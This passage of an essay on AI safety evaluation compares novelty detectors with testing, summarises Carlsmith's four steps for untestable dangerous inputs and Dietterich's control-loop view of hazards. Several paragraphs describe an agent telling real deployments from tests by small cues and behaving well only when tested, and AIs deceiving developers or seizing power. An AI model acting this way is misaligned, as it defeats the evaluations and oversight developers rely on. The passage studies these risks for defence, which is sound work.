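Replacing tests with novelty detection is most attractive for Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, which nobody can test directly. These inputs are by definition outside the tested regime, so a perfect detector would flag them all and the AI would never act on one. In effect, the developer would commit never to rely on the AI's good behaviour where a failure would be irreversible.

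That policy rules out more useful work as AIs become more capable because, as Carlsmith points out, safe inputs become scarcer. An AI that was extremely good at persuading people could be dangerous in any long conversation, and one that was extremely good at hacking could be dangerous on most computers. A detector that flagged all of these situations would leave the AI with almost nothing to do.

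A real detector could also make the opposite mistake and accept a dangerous input because it resembles a safe one. Suppose evaluators test an agent on the servers of an invented company, made as realistic as possible, and use the logs as the detector's reference set. When the agent later works for a real company, its logs look much the same, so the detector raises no alarm. But a capable agent might work out from a few details, such as files with ten years of edit history, that the new setting is real. If it behaved well in the tests only because it recognised them as tests, its behaviour could change completely. Those details would barely affect a score averaged over the whole log.

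Developers can look for such cues by training a classifier to tell test logs from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the logs contain cues that an agent could also use, and the developers can remove the ones they identify. This works only for settings where real logs already exist, so it can't be used for a dangerous situation that has never occurred. A detector that reads the agent's internal activity might notice that the agent is reasoning differently, but such detectors were unreliable in the experiments on "quirky" models.

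Carlsmith's own approach puts the weight elsewhere. In a talk, Carlsmith (2025) describes four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on the safe inputs available for testing.
2. Make sure that it isn't deceiving the developers about how it will behave later.
3. Study how good behaviour carries over to new kinds of input, until there are good grounds for expecting it to carry over to dangerous ones.
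4. Give the AI instructions that forbid it to seize power.

For the third step, he suggests studying similar transitions between different kinds of safe input. He thinks developers could learn a great deal this way, because they can run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can on people, and other AIs can help. He expects the second step to be the hardest, since an AI trying to mislead its developers can distort the evidence they collect in all the other steps.

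Carlsmith doesn't regard the untestable step as hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if given a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt, after many partial tests. In both cases, people had a good understanding of what would happen, and developers don't yet understand AIs nearly as well. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that an AI has to be safe only on the dangerous inputs it meets. That narrows the task but leaves the problem of AIs that fake good behaviour.

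The talk also describes a kind of novelty that no input detector would flag. When a developer replaces a model with a more capable one, nobody has tested the new system's behaviour, even if the inputs stay the same. Carlsmith thinks it is safer to raise an AI's capabilities while its options are still limited, test it there, and only then give it more freedom. Doing both at once puts a system that nobody knows well into the dangerous setting.

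### Turning alarms into new tests

Dietterich gives detectors a different role. For known hazards, he wants developers to follow traditional safety engineering and collect training data for each part of the design domain. For unknown hazards, he treats safety as a control problem, with the organisations that build, run and regulate the system acting as the controller. They have to notice disturbances and correct them before they cause harm, and two of their main indicators are the numbers of anomalies and near misses.

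A near miss can occur on inputs that no novelty detector would flag. In Dietterich's example, a self-driving car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian notices the car and jumps out of the way, so the car measures a distance of more than two metres and records no problem. To find such cases, the software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich says AI still lacks good methods for this.

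Dietterich also borrows the idea that a resilient system is "poised to adapt" from David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail. Engineers usually treat a design as finished once they release it. He wants them to keep the design process ready to resume, so that when an alarm signals a new hazard, they can quickly return to an earlier decision and start a redesign.

The car industry formalizes this cycle in a standard called Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), which the SMIRK team followed. Developers first test the known hazardous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. They add each one they find to the known scenarios, and they change the system if the remaining risk is too high. Hodge and colleagues extend the cycle past deployment with an update strategy for responding to a monitor's alerts. It covers the immediate action, an assessment of how serious the alert is,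 and the steps to fix its cause.

If reviewers sort the flagged cases into kinds, operators can estimate how often new kinds will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance that the next flagged case is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds found exactly once divided by the number of flagged cases. If 1,000 flagged cases include 30 kinds that occurred once, the next flagged case has about a 3% chance of being of a new kind. The estimate covers only cases the detector flags.

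The earlier example with 40% recall shows why that limit matters. The detector flags 400 of the 1,000 novel inputs. Suppose the developers turn all of these into tests and fix every failure they find, so that the system handles those kinds of input as well as familiar ones. The other 600 are still novel and unflagged, so the expected number of failures stays at seven in a million. The system is more useful because it no longer stops 400 times, but it is hardly any safer. The fixes may also help with some related inputs that the detector misses, but developers can't assume they will.

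To reduce the seven failures, testers have to find novel inputs that the detector accepts, by searching deliberately, investigating near misses and complaints, or reading random samples. If they find half of the 600 and the developers fix those failures too, the expected total falls to four. Testers with limited time should therefore focus on situations that the detector is likely to accept and the system is likely to get wrong, starting with those where the first failure would do the most harm.

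This is harder to organise for a general-purpose AI than for a car. Dietterich points out that such a system has no defined operational design domain unless a company builds it into a narrow product. New technology also keeps changing what people can do with it, and he considers the organisations and regulations responsible for it poorly developed. An operator can still compare inputs with the evaluation data, but no one has agreed on a boundary at which the system should stop.
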